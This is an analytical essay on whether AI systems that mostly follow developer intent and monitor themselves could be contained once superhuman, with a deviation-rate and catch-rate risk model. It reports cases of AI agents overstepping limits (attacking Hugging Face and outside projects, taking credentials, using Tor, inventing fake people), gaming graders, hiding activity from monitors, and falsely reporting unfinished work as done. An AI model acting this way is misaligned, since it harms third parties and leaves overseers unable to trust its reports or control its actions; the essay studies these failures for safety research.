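# Would self-monitoring and mostly following developer intent contain a superhuman AI that sometimes goes off target?

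## What exactly is being asked, and why do researchers disagree?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. The alignment problem exists because developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training instead of writing it line by line. They train a large language model (a program that learns to predict text, and through that to answer questions and carry out tasks) on a vast body of human writing, then reinforce the answers and actions they prefer. Any aims the model ends up with come from that training, and developers can discover them only by watching the model, questioning it or examining its internals. These models increasingly work as agents, which take a goal, use software tools and perform long strings of actions with little supervision.

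Many researchers think that present AI systems usually do what their developers intended. It is an open question whether that level of reliability would still be good enough for an AI more capable than people, and whether such an AI could catch its own lapses before they did lasting harm.

### The exchange of November 2025

Two alignment researchers disagreed about this question in an online discussion in November 2025. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued that alignment was on track to be solved. Seth Herd, who spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks before turning to AI safety, thought this was far from settled.

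The older theory of how AI goes wrong predicts that a system under heavy training pressure will come to value some stand-in for what its developers want, such as a test score. Garriga-Alonso said he saw the opposite happen, with models getting both smarter and better at following intent as developers applied more pressure. He thought some of the well-known counterexamples were misunderstandings. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had built a simulated trading firm where colleagues gave a ChatGPT-powered agent a tip about a coming merger and told the agent that everyone was counting on it. The agent bought the shares, which was insider trading. Garriga-Alonso thought it had taken a hint, as a junior trader might. He noted that the rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged such trades and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged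 them. This is decent evidence that models obey wishes that are spelled out. It is weaker evidence about how they act in situations the instructions don't cover, which will always exist because developers will never write down everything they want.

He had two more reasons. First, models write out their reasoning before they act (researchers call this the chain of thought), and although that reasoning contains many kinds of admissions, he knew of no case of a model scheming there to take over the world. Second, he expected developers to get many tries. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an early 2026 survey of the debate, quotes him saying that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", because no single new model will be far enough ahead of the rest to seize a decisive advantage.

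Herd questioned how far the trend would hold more than the trend itself. He argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that today's agents don't seek power because they plan too badly to benefit from it. But developers are training them to reason better about cause and effect, because long tasks require it, and a good enough reasoner will notice that power would help it achieve its goals. Garriga-Alonso expected that an AI with roughly human morality, which had also read all the stories of how takeovers go wrong, would not attempt one. Herd replied that nothing prevents an agent from seizing power and using it to do what it considers good. Garriga-Alonso answered that if the AI's goal is already to be a helpful and harmless assistant, seizing power would defeat that goal, and he thought it highly likely that AIs had absorbed it well enough.

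Herd also reported that Google's Gemini had lied to him repeatedly the day before, which served neither Google nor him, and he blamed rushed training. He was planning an essay on whether going off target now and then would be disastrous in a superhuman intelligence, or whether mostly following developer intent would be enough if the system had some way to monitor itself. He thought nobody had much idea yet. He did grant that Garriga-Alonso's point was growing on him, and that the good behaviour of current models should not be dismissed.

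Another participant proposed a test case that separates the camps better than general statements do. Suppose a leading lab wanted an AI to block every rival attempt at general AI until 2125, otherwise disturb the world as little as possible, and then delete itself. Could the lab get exactly that with current alignment methods and their natural successors? The proposer thought humanity was nowhere near it, and that the AI would do many other things and not delete itself. Garriga-Alonso thought the alignment part would work, with about a 5% chance of failure, though he doubted that any AI could gain so large an advantage. Someone else put the chance of success below 50% but considered the task much harder than the real one, which is to have an AI at each stage that doesn't sabotage the next stage of research.

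Much of the disagreement is about whether evidence from current models will hold for superhuman ones. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said much the same. Greenblatt also doesn't accept that current models mostly follow developer intent. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

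Neither Herd nor Garriga-Alonso has changed sides. As of September 2026, Herd's stated position was that language-model agents stay alignable until they are roughly as autonomous and competent as a person, after which "it gets really dicey". He puts the risk to humanity's long-term survival in the 50% range. None of his post titles up to 10 September 2026 indicates an answer to the question he raised. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because, he told Transformer, there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He added a note to his original essay calling a footnote in defence of insider trading naive and saying the rest might be too. No title on his blog up to April 2026 suggests a retraction, but those posts predate the incidents of summer 2026, so they don't show what he thought of those incidents.

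### What counts as following intent

Developer intent is what the people who train and deploy an AI want it to do, whether or not they wrote it down. User intent is what the person giving the AI a task wants. The two usually match, because developers want users to get good service, but they differ when, for example, a customer asks a company's support agent for a refund that company policy forbids.

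An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its developer or user wants. This differs from sharing human values in general, and an intent-aligned AI can serve bad people well. Herd considers this one of the approach's serious problems because it would let selfish people seize control. He still expects developers to keep pursuing intent alignment, because an AI that follows instructions looks easier to build than one with a correct and complete ethics.

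The fullest account of that target comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). He wants AIs whose only goal is maximum obedience to their instructions. The AI should do its best to follow the intent behind its instructions as well as the words, in all situations, including unforeseen ones. People should also be able to get a precise and faithful account of what it did, observed and chose, at whatever level of detail they like, by asking it, reading its chain of thought or inspecting its internals. He does not require the AI to love humanity, or to be incapable of causing harm when ordered to.

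Barak expects no guarantees, only better and better approximations, and he compares this with cryptography. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key, so twenty extra bits multiply that work by about a million. If the attacker's work grew only as the square of the defender's, the defender would have to do a thousand times as much work for the same gain. No one knows which kind of curve alignment follows as developers spend more computing power on it. This matters because Barak wants "multiple 9's of reliability" before AIs take on work that needs it, and each added nine (from 99.9% to 99.99%, say) cuts failures by a factor of ten.

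Barak worries more about partial success than about total failure. He calls this the alignment "uncanny valley", where AIs are obedient enough for companies to deploy and profit from but have edge cases that come to light too late. When a commenter objected that deliberate deception by an AI would be more than an edge case, Barak replied that he counted it as a form of the same thing. He added that developers can currently tolerate alignment failures because a person reads most AI output and is responsible for the result, but that he doubts this will last.

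A deviation is an action or goal of the AI that its developers did not intend and would reject if they understood it, whatever the AI's motive. Much of the November discussion was a dispute about motive. One participant had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document, and it invented some, then invented more when he insisted on real ones. He called this lying. Others saw no intent to deceive and called it hallucination, the usual word for a model's confident fabrications. It counts as a deviation under this definition whether or not ChatGPT meant to deceive.

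"Superhuman" means more capable than the best people at the tasks in question. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades without causing concern. Superhuman ability becomes worrying only when it extends to planning, programming, persuasion and research. At that point people can no longer tell good work from bad by looking at it. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that once an AI is more powerful than people, the range of actions open to it widens radically, including hiding what it has done.

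Containing such a system here means keeping the harm from its deviations within what people can notice and undo, so the system doesn't have to be perfect. If an agent misfiles a thousand documents, the harm is containable as long as somebody notices and there is a backup. Posting even one set of medical records online does harm that can't be contained, because nobody can make the strangers who read them forget.

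### Nearly always right, or always nearly right

The claim that AIs "mostly" follow intent can mean two different things, and people in this debate slide between them.

An agent that handles a company's invoices might pay 999 out of 1,000 correctly but pay one supplier twice because the same invoice came by email and by post. Its aim was right all along, and it handles the next invoice as the company wants. Here "mostly" means that nearly every action is right. The double payment is a slip, meaning a deviation confined to one action or task.

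Now suppose an agent manages an executive's calendar. She wants to meet the people she needs to meet, but the agent has learned a very similar goal, which is to avoid clashes. For months the difference is invisible, since avoiding clashes is most of what a good assistant does. But the agent also steers colleagues towards email, lets an awkward client's request go stale, and books her travel for the weeks when people most want to see her. Here "mostly" following intent means that the agent's goal is always close to the intended one but never exactly the same. This is a standing deviation, a goal that differs from the intended one and shapes behaviour across many tasks. A cleverer agent with the same goal would be better at discouraging people from asking for meetings at all.

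Counting errors won't reliably distinguish an agent that slips from one with a different goal. The calendar agent may well make fewer errors, because its goal and the executive's lead to different choices only in awkward weeks. A slip isn't always the milder problem either, since one wrong command can delete a database.

Garriga-Alonso's evidence bears mostly on rate. One of his critics in the November discussion addressed closeness, arguing that reading a model's reasoning gives good evidence that it isn't pursuing some random goal behind a polite front, but much weaker evidence that its idea of people having a good life matches people's own. Garriga-Alonso agreed that putting current AIs' understanding of human values straight into a superintelligence would be fatal. His optimism depends on a further claim, that a nearly aligned AI will refine its own goals as it gets smarter.

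### What a self-monitor has to do

Self-monitoring is any check on an AI's conduct carried out by the AI itself or another copy of the same model. It does not include supervision by an older or weaker model, which Garriga-Alonso also counts on. But part of his confidence does come from self-monitoring. He reported that a model that has cheated on a task will say so when asked, and he guessed that the labs already have models police their own cheating.

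For self-monitoring to contain anything, the monitor has to complete four steps. In the invoice case, it first has to notice that two payments of the same amount went to the same supplier. Then it has to judge that this is a deviation, since two equal payments could also be instalments. Next, it has to stop the second payment or reverse it while the bank still allows that. Finally, it has to report the incident to a person, who may know that this supplier sends everything twice.

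The catch rate is the share of deviations that a check both notices and stops before harm is done, which is the chance of getting through the first three steps. Failures compound across the steps, so a monitor that succeeds 90% of the time at each one, given that it got through the one before, catches only about 73% of deviations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The calendar agent would do far worse because of poor judgement. It can see that the client's request has gone stale, but it would count that as a success because its goal is a calendar without clashes.

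A model can fail to report a problem even when it does everything else right. Garriga-Alonso tried the request for quotations himself on a version of ChatGPT that reasons before it answers, and read its chain of thought. The model failed to extract text from the scan, so it looked the article up on the web and returned a genuine quotation from there. It never mentioned that it could not read the file, which was the one problem the user could have fixed.

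## How often do present systems go off target?

AI companies and government testers have measured how often present systems go off target. The rates they found for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, range from about one task in 740 to nearly two in three. Most of that spread comes from the conditions the testers chose, so a rate means little unless those conditions are reported with it.

### What the UK government's testers found

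In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, ran seven models through a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times in total. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They shut everything down within about an hour and then reviewed all the runs. AISI's August *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

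Agents overstepped in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%), but the models differed a lot. Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and Sol took the other two. These are small samples, and one run in 35 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 15%. The ten runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

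The test conditions made it more likely that agents would go out of bounds. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it didn't cover what they could do on the open internet. Errors in some prompts also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of bounds. These errors are only part of the explanation, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI still doesn't know how far the agents believed that the people they were deceiving were real.

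AISI then built a test around this kind of attack. It simulated a difficult hacking challenge in which the internet seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing real was at risk. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had carried out unrequested attacks on outside software projects in these simulations.

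How often Astra went after outside targets depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, reports that it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, even though it was easy to guess that such targets were off limits. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Garriga-Alonso saw the same pattern in the insider-trading experiment, where the model nearly always obeyed a wish that someone had spelled out.

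In a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of the task in its chain of thought every time. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies (27%). In some of those cases, it had recognised that the replies were automated. It also often considered whether the whole environment was a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the result is much less worrying. AISI is still testing whether that is the case, and it notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models called real systems simulated and then attacked them.

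### The developers' own figures

OpenAI's card compares Astra with Sol on many more tests. This table collects the main ones, including one that Apollo Research ran.

| Test | What counted as a deviation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Working around an access error or policy notice | 64% | 19% |
| Planted target | Attacking an off-limits system during a near-impossible hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
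| Research data (Apollo) | Falsifying labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Office software | Unauthorised purchases, leaks, deletions and the like | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office software, with rules on when to ask first | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Blocked command | Retrying or bypassing after a second model has refused | 5% | 0% |
| Replayed coding work, minor | Lower-severity flags, such as overclaiming success | 19.46% | 13.62% |
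| Replayed coding work, serious | Acts a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra does better than Sol in every row, but a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Astra never attacked the planted target, yet it went after outside targets in 12% of AISI's simulated runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. OpenAI built the planted-target test after the Hugging Face incident (described below) and says it did not train Astra on copies of the test. It still warns that zero attacks on two planted systems can't show that Astra respects every other boundary.

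The last two rows come closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new one while another AI simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then graded each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, and level 4 means the act seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, Sol received 73, and neither received any at level 4. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

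Whether Astra "mostly" follows intent depends on how serious a deviation must be to count. Serious deviations occur in about one task in 1,600, and minor ones in about one in seven. Astra improved on Sol, but not in every respect, as the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials.

In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reward hacks (gets credit for a task without really doing it) about 20% of the time on tasks that can't be done honestly, even when the instructions clearly forbid it. He found this somewhat alarming because earlier models had a similar rate, and he guesses that Anthropic had been trying to lower it.

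### Why a stress-test rate isn't a deployment rate

A stress test measures how often a model misbehaves once testers have put it in an awkward situation. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often such situations arise. It is the sum, over all situations, of each one's frequency multiplied by the chance that the model deviates in it. If Sol bypasses 64% of the warnings it encounters but encounters one in only 1 of every 200 tasks (an invented figure), it would overstep this way in 0.32% of tasks.

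OpenAI also chooses hard cases on purpose. Its planted-target test uses the most difficult problems in a hacking benchmark, and its warnings test begins just after the model has hit the barrier. Both tests leave out safeguards that the model normally runs with, which would plausibly stop some of what it tries. The 64% and 55.4% figures therefore don't describe how Sol behaves in normal use.

But the first factor can grow, because an agent with a longer task and wider access will run into more barriers. The same model can therefore go off target more often when its users give it bigger tasks. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

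Misbehaviour rates measured in tests can also be too low. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples, Astra at its highest reasoning effort wrote that it might be under evaluation. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way. In the replayed coding work, the rate of such suspicions was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained Astra's better result, OpenAI dropped every task where either model had voiced the suspicion. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check doesn't account for suspicions that a model had but didn't write down.

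### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two accounts published on the same day in August, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by Redwood and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. An earlier OpenAI presentation covered more, including unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May.

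Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Those 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. But of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, over 90% took part. The second figure is better evidence of what such an agent does when it has the opportunity. It also matters that around 95% of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and describes as highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off.

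ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. These broken tasks are accidental, because exploitability is hard to check. Agents stuck with them looked for ways to cheat, and within hours had worked out how to generate the answers. They didn't submit them because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had and received full marks.

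The agents had been instructed to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical before they joined it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning from the investigation. The agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

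The investigators attribute the agents' decision to continue to a belief that research into cheating would help the whole group, and to a general inclination to help their "peers". Some agents risked or wrecked their own runs to get information for the others. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain settings, so they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, but the investigators had no remit to check this. The investigators' account of motives is less reliable than their counts because they had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they found that the copies tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about.

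At least one agent worked out what another was probably doing, called it malicious and refused to take part. A reader of the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, pointed out the passage.

The agents completed the first two of the four steps that self-monitoring requires. They noticed what they were doing and correctly judged that it was a deviation, but they failed at the third step, which was to stop. A large share of the runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some external process killed them, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. A better ability to notice deviations would have helped little here, or in the simulated runs in which Astra considered the limits of its task and then crossed them.

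The incident also counts against Garriga-Alonso's view that training pressure was not teaching models to value a stand-in such as a test score. Hundreds of agents broke into a company's servers in the hope of a pass mark, which looks a lot like valuing the score. But this is one incident, involving mostly one unreleased model. The agents also showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake. Even when they tampered with their own records, the reasoning that the investigators read was always about fooling an automated grader, never people.

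### Overselling, stopping early and hiding problems

Most users will never see anything like this. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes much more mundane problems, which he saw mainly in his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks, and to test the result. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. Another time an AI ran a script to set up some new machines, got error messages showing the script had failed, and reported that the job was done.

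Greenblatt found it hard to keep the model from stopping early. He gave it a checklist to complete before it could finish, but it skipped steps or cited time constraints that didn't exist. He then let it exit only by stating that it had thoroughly completed everything, and it sometimes made this statement falsely. On some very hard tasks with no clean automatic grading, he has seen Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Once, when he had an AI merge several attempts at a problem, it didn't mention that one of them was blatantly cheating until he asked. Having a second AI review the work helps, though the first AI's write-up often misleads the reviewer.

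Greenblatt calls the common thread "apparent-success-seeking", a drive to look as though the task went well. He suspects the models picked up several habits because training on hard-to-check work rewarded results that looked good, and he doesn't think they are plotting anything. He also warns that his usage is unusual, because he leaves agents running unsupervised for long stretches on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects people who do routine programming and watch closely to see much less of this.

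OpenAI has measured something similar on coding tasks it chose because they encourage models to misreport their work. At maximum effort, Sol made false claims about what it had done four times as often as Astra. On tasks that needed an unavailable search tool, Sol failed to report the problem ten times as often. So this sort of deviation can become rarer from one model to the next, at least where a developer has a test for it.

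### Misconduct or misunderstanding?

A sceptic could blame most of this on incompetence or misread instructions. Greenblatt says that for many of his examples he can't tell how much is misalignment and how much is lack of ability. In the conversion case, he thinks the model may have been reluctant to touch the existing tests because training had punished that as cheating. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to a mix of eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

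Test results support this view. Rules about when to ask before acting cut Sol's deviations in office software by more than half, and a clearer ban on internet use cut the rate of Astra's simulated attacks from 12% to 0.4%. Better instructions wouldn't have helped this readily if the models had been determined to do the wrong thing.

Großmann objects that nobody can observe an intention directly, so after a bad outcome it is easy to decide that the outcome was "unintended" and that the AI must have been misaligned. He would rather judge a system against a target fixed in advance, much as people are judged in negligence law by what they could have known at the time. By that standard AISI's agents have a partial defence, because nobody had told them how to use the internet. The defence is weak, because nobody could reasonably read a prompt about a simulated network as permission to invent fake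 people to pressure a stranger into approving malicious code.

The best reply to the sceptic who blames incompetence is that the errors mostly overstate the quality of the work. A merely incompetent worker would undersell good work about as often as he oversold bad work, but Greenblatt virtually never sees an AI say that it may have done a poor job. The models also tend to answer correctly as soon as someone asks whether they finished, which suggests that they already had the information. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the question may simply prompt them to re-examine the work.

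Better instructions don't eliminate off-target behavior, either. Astra's rate in office software fell only from 3.4% to 3.0% when it was given the rules on asking first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told plainly which method they could use, so misunderstanding can't explain that attack, though it probably explains many of the minor flags.

The cause often doesn't matter for containment, because unfinished work that looks finished does the same damage either way, but it does matter for self-monitoring. A model that has misread its instructions is likely to misread them again when it checks its own work, so it fails at the second step, judging. A model that knows it is overstepping passes that step but still needs something to make it stop.

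### Incident counts without a denominator

AI companies have disclosed a series of incidents since the summer of 2026, but the growing count does not show how often their systems go off target. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 documented cases of misbehaviour by the big developers' agents, such as defying a user's wishes, escaping from a test environment or inventing results. In late September Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most of these incidents came from internal safety testing, most are not public, and they are not known to have caused tangible harm. On 16 September OpenAI had itself described six cases in which models covered up mistakes, made up data or moved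 files onto the open internet.

By October, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations of possible unauthorised activity by its agents. One case involved the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agent was given the harmless task of summarising public data on medical spending, and when the site blocked its access by one route, the agent tried another.

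We can't calculate a rate from the reported tens of thousands of incidents because the total number of runs wasn't reported. Suppose there were 30,000 incidents. The rate would be one in 1,000 if the companies' agents carried out 30 million runs over the period, but one in 100,000 if they carried out 3 billion. The higher rate is roughly the rate of serious flags that OpenAI found for Sol in its replayed coding work.

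The numerator is uncertain too, because it depends on what is counted. Hugging Face was one incident, or about 700 if each agent that joined counts separately. AISI's test can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. METR's 44 and the companies' tens of thousands may differ partly because METR and the companies counted different things.

The count also depends on how hard people look. AISI caught its agents through general security monitoring, because one of them used Tor, and it is now rechecking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards for about two months when the company opened its security investigation on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage. A company that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't, and so will look worse. METR's proposal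 that companies track incidents systematically would help, provided they also published how many runs they had searched.

OpenAI could now supply both numbers needed to calculate how often its own agents go off target. It is reviewing 50 petabytes of data, with AI doing much of the sifting, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Indian Express's report on the review gives the volume of data, the daily cost and the number of organisations informed, but no count of runs.

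## When does a rare deviation become a disaster?

Even a reliable deviation rate wouldn't be enough to predict how much harm an AI will do, because many deviations do little damage and people can undo many of the others. A rough estimate also needs the number of consequential actions the AI takes, meaning actions that change something in the world, such as making a payment or deleting a file. It needs the share of deviations that would be irreversible, which here means that they would do serious harm nobody could undo. And it needs the share of those that the monitor misses. Multiplying the four numbers gives a simple model:

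*expected disasters per year = consequential actions per year × deviation rate × share of deviations that would be irreversible × share of those that the monitor misses*

In an example with invented numbers, a superhuman system takes a billion consequential actions a year and goes off target once in every 100,000, or 10,000 times a year. If one in 1,000 of those deviations is irreversible, the system produces 10 irreversible deviations a year. A monitor that catches 99% of them lets through 0.1 a year on average. Assuming they occur independently, the chance of at least one getting through in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. If the monitor catches only half of them, 5 a year get through on average and a disaster is almost certain.

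| Dangerous deviations caught | Missed per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The catch rate in the table is for dangerous deviations only, and it can be very different from the overall rate. A monitor that catches 99% of 10,000 deviations still misses 100, which could include all 10 dangerous ones.

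A tenfold improvement in any one factor cuts expected disasters tenfold. But if a developer makes a model ten times more reliable and then gives it ten times as much work, the expected number of disasters stays the same.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that customers' software had made with Anthropic's models. Claude, Anthropic's own model, judged 0.8% of them irreversible. That is eight times the share in the invented example, but it would be a mistake to use it in place of that share, because it covers all actions, and deviations may be more or less reversible than the average action. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent but rarely causes serious harm. The share of actions that are both irreversible and disastrous must be far smaller, and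 Anthropic didn't estimate it.

### What the multiplication leaves out

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses how AI might contribute to extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It does not multiply its risk factors into one score, partly because a single zero would make the whole product zero. The model above has this problem. It predicts no disasters from an AI that never takes an irreversible action, yet a long series of reversible changes could still leave people in a position they can't get out of. The model helps show which factor matters most in a given case, but it treats deviations as separate accidents, which they often won't be.

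If a company runs a million copies of one model, every copy has the same flaws. An average of 0.1 missed disasters a year could mean a 10% chance of one disaster, or a 0.1% chance that some unusual event triggers the same error in every copy and causes 100 disasters on the same day. People are much more likely to recover from one disaster than from 100 at once.

Safeguards can fail together too. Two monitors that each miss one in 100 dangerous deviations will both miss one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if they miss the same ones. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore think that the number of safeguards matters less than whether they depend on the same things, such as one network or one source of information.

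Some deviations do no direct damage but make later ones harder to correct. Suppose one of the year's 10,000 deviations switches off the monitor, and nobody notices for a month. All of that month's dangerous deviations get through. That is 0.83 on average, about eight times as many as the working monitor lets through in a year. In the model, the original deviation would still count as harmless, because the monitor can be turned back on. AISI's agent did something similar when it edited its earlier activity to look innocent.

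A slip can also outlast the task it happened in. For example, an agent that keeps notes between tasks might wrongly record that its manager has approved all payments to a new supplier. Every later session that reads the note will repeat the mistake, so the slip becomes a standing deviation even though the model hasn't changed.

Deviations can spread between agents in a similar way. If each one causes r more on average, a single deviation leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the deviation keeps spreading until it has reached every agent or something stops it. In the Hugging Face attack, r must have been above 1 for a while, because the number of agents taking part grew to about 700.

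### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and all that matters is the AI's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This requires that all the world's AI systems together can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources. Errors are then tolerable because, if the systems start to behave badly, developers can train them on the bad cases and change their behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

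Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss that any one decision can cause if the AI behaves perfectly afterwards. Let k be the delay, in decisions, before developers can train the AI on the results. The aim is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned AI, within a fixed multiple of ρk√T.

This is reassuring because the bound grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. Suppose a shop's AI can lose at most $10 per decision and makes 10 decisions before each retraining, so that ρk is $100, and suppose the fixed multiple is 1. The loss over 10,000 decisions is then at most $10,000, or an average of $1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. The AI keeps making mistakes, but it learns from them fast enough to bring down the average loss. If one decision could destroy the shop,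 though, the bound would be useless, because the AI could destroy the shop on the first day without exceeding the bound.

Christiano acknowledges that a bound of this form has been proved only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, but he expects it to hold roughly for neural networks too. The bound also assumes that developers can score decisions correctly, which is doubtful given how often Greenblatt saw models present unfinished work as finished.

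Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong there if people couldn't understand the steps. The calendar agent that quietly discourages meetings does its damage this way, through decisions that wouldn't alarm anyone individually.

A later reviewer of Christiano's post thought that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment, though without anything close to a formal proof. If that is right, it supports Garriga-Alonso's optimism about current systems, but it doesn't settle what happens when a single mistake can cause a disaster.

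The worst case matters more than the average in high-stakes settings, where "a single failure could be catastrophic" (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). To improve the worst case, the researchers had an adversary look for inputs that made a model fail, then trained the model on those inputs. They tested this on a deliberately narrow task, generating text in which nobody gets injured. Redwood Research's follow-up, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, reports that the training neither lowered the rate of random failures nor eliminated very blatant ones. Very high reliability was therefore hard to get even on a toy problem, though the researchers thought that poor choices in their training process might explain this, so the method could still work.

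Whether a superhuman system is in a low-stakes setting depends on what people let it do. If it only proves theorems, has no internet access, and has each proof checked by a simple program, its errors do very little harm. One error could be a catastrophe if the same system manages a power grid or trains its own successor.

The most valuable uses of a superhuman system tend to violate Christiano's conditions. People will want it to do work that they can't do themselves, so they will struggle to score its decisions. It will work fast and so make more decisions before anyone can retrain it, which raises k. Giving it wide access raises ρ. Most of its decisions would probably still be low-stakes, but good average performance would be little evidence that it handles the few high-stakes ones well.

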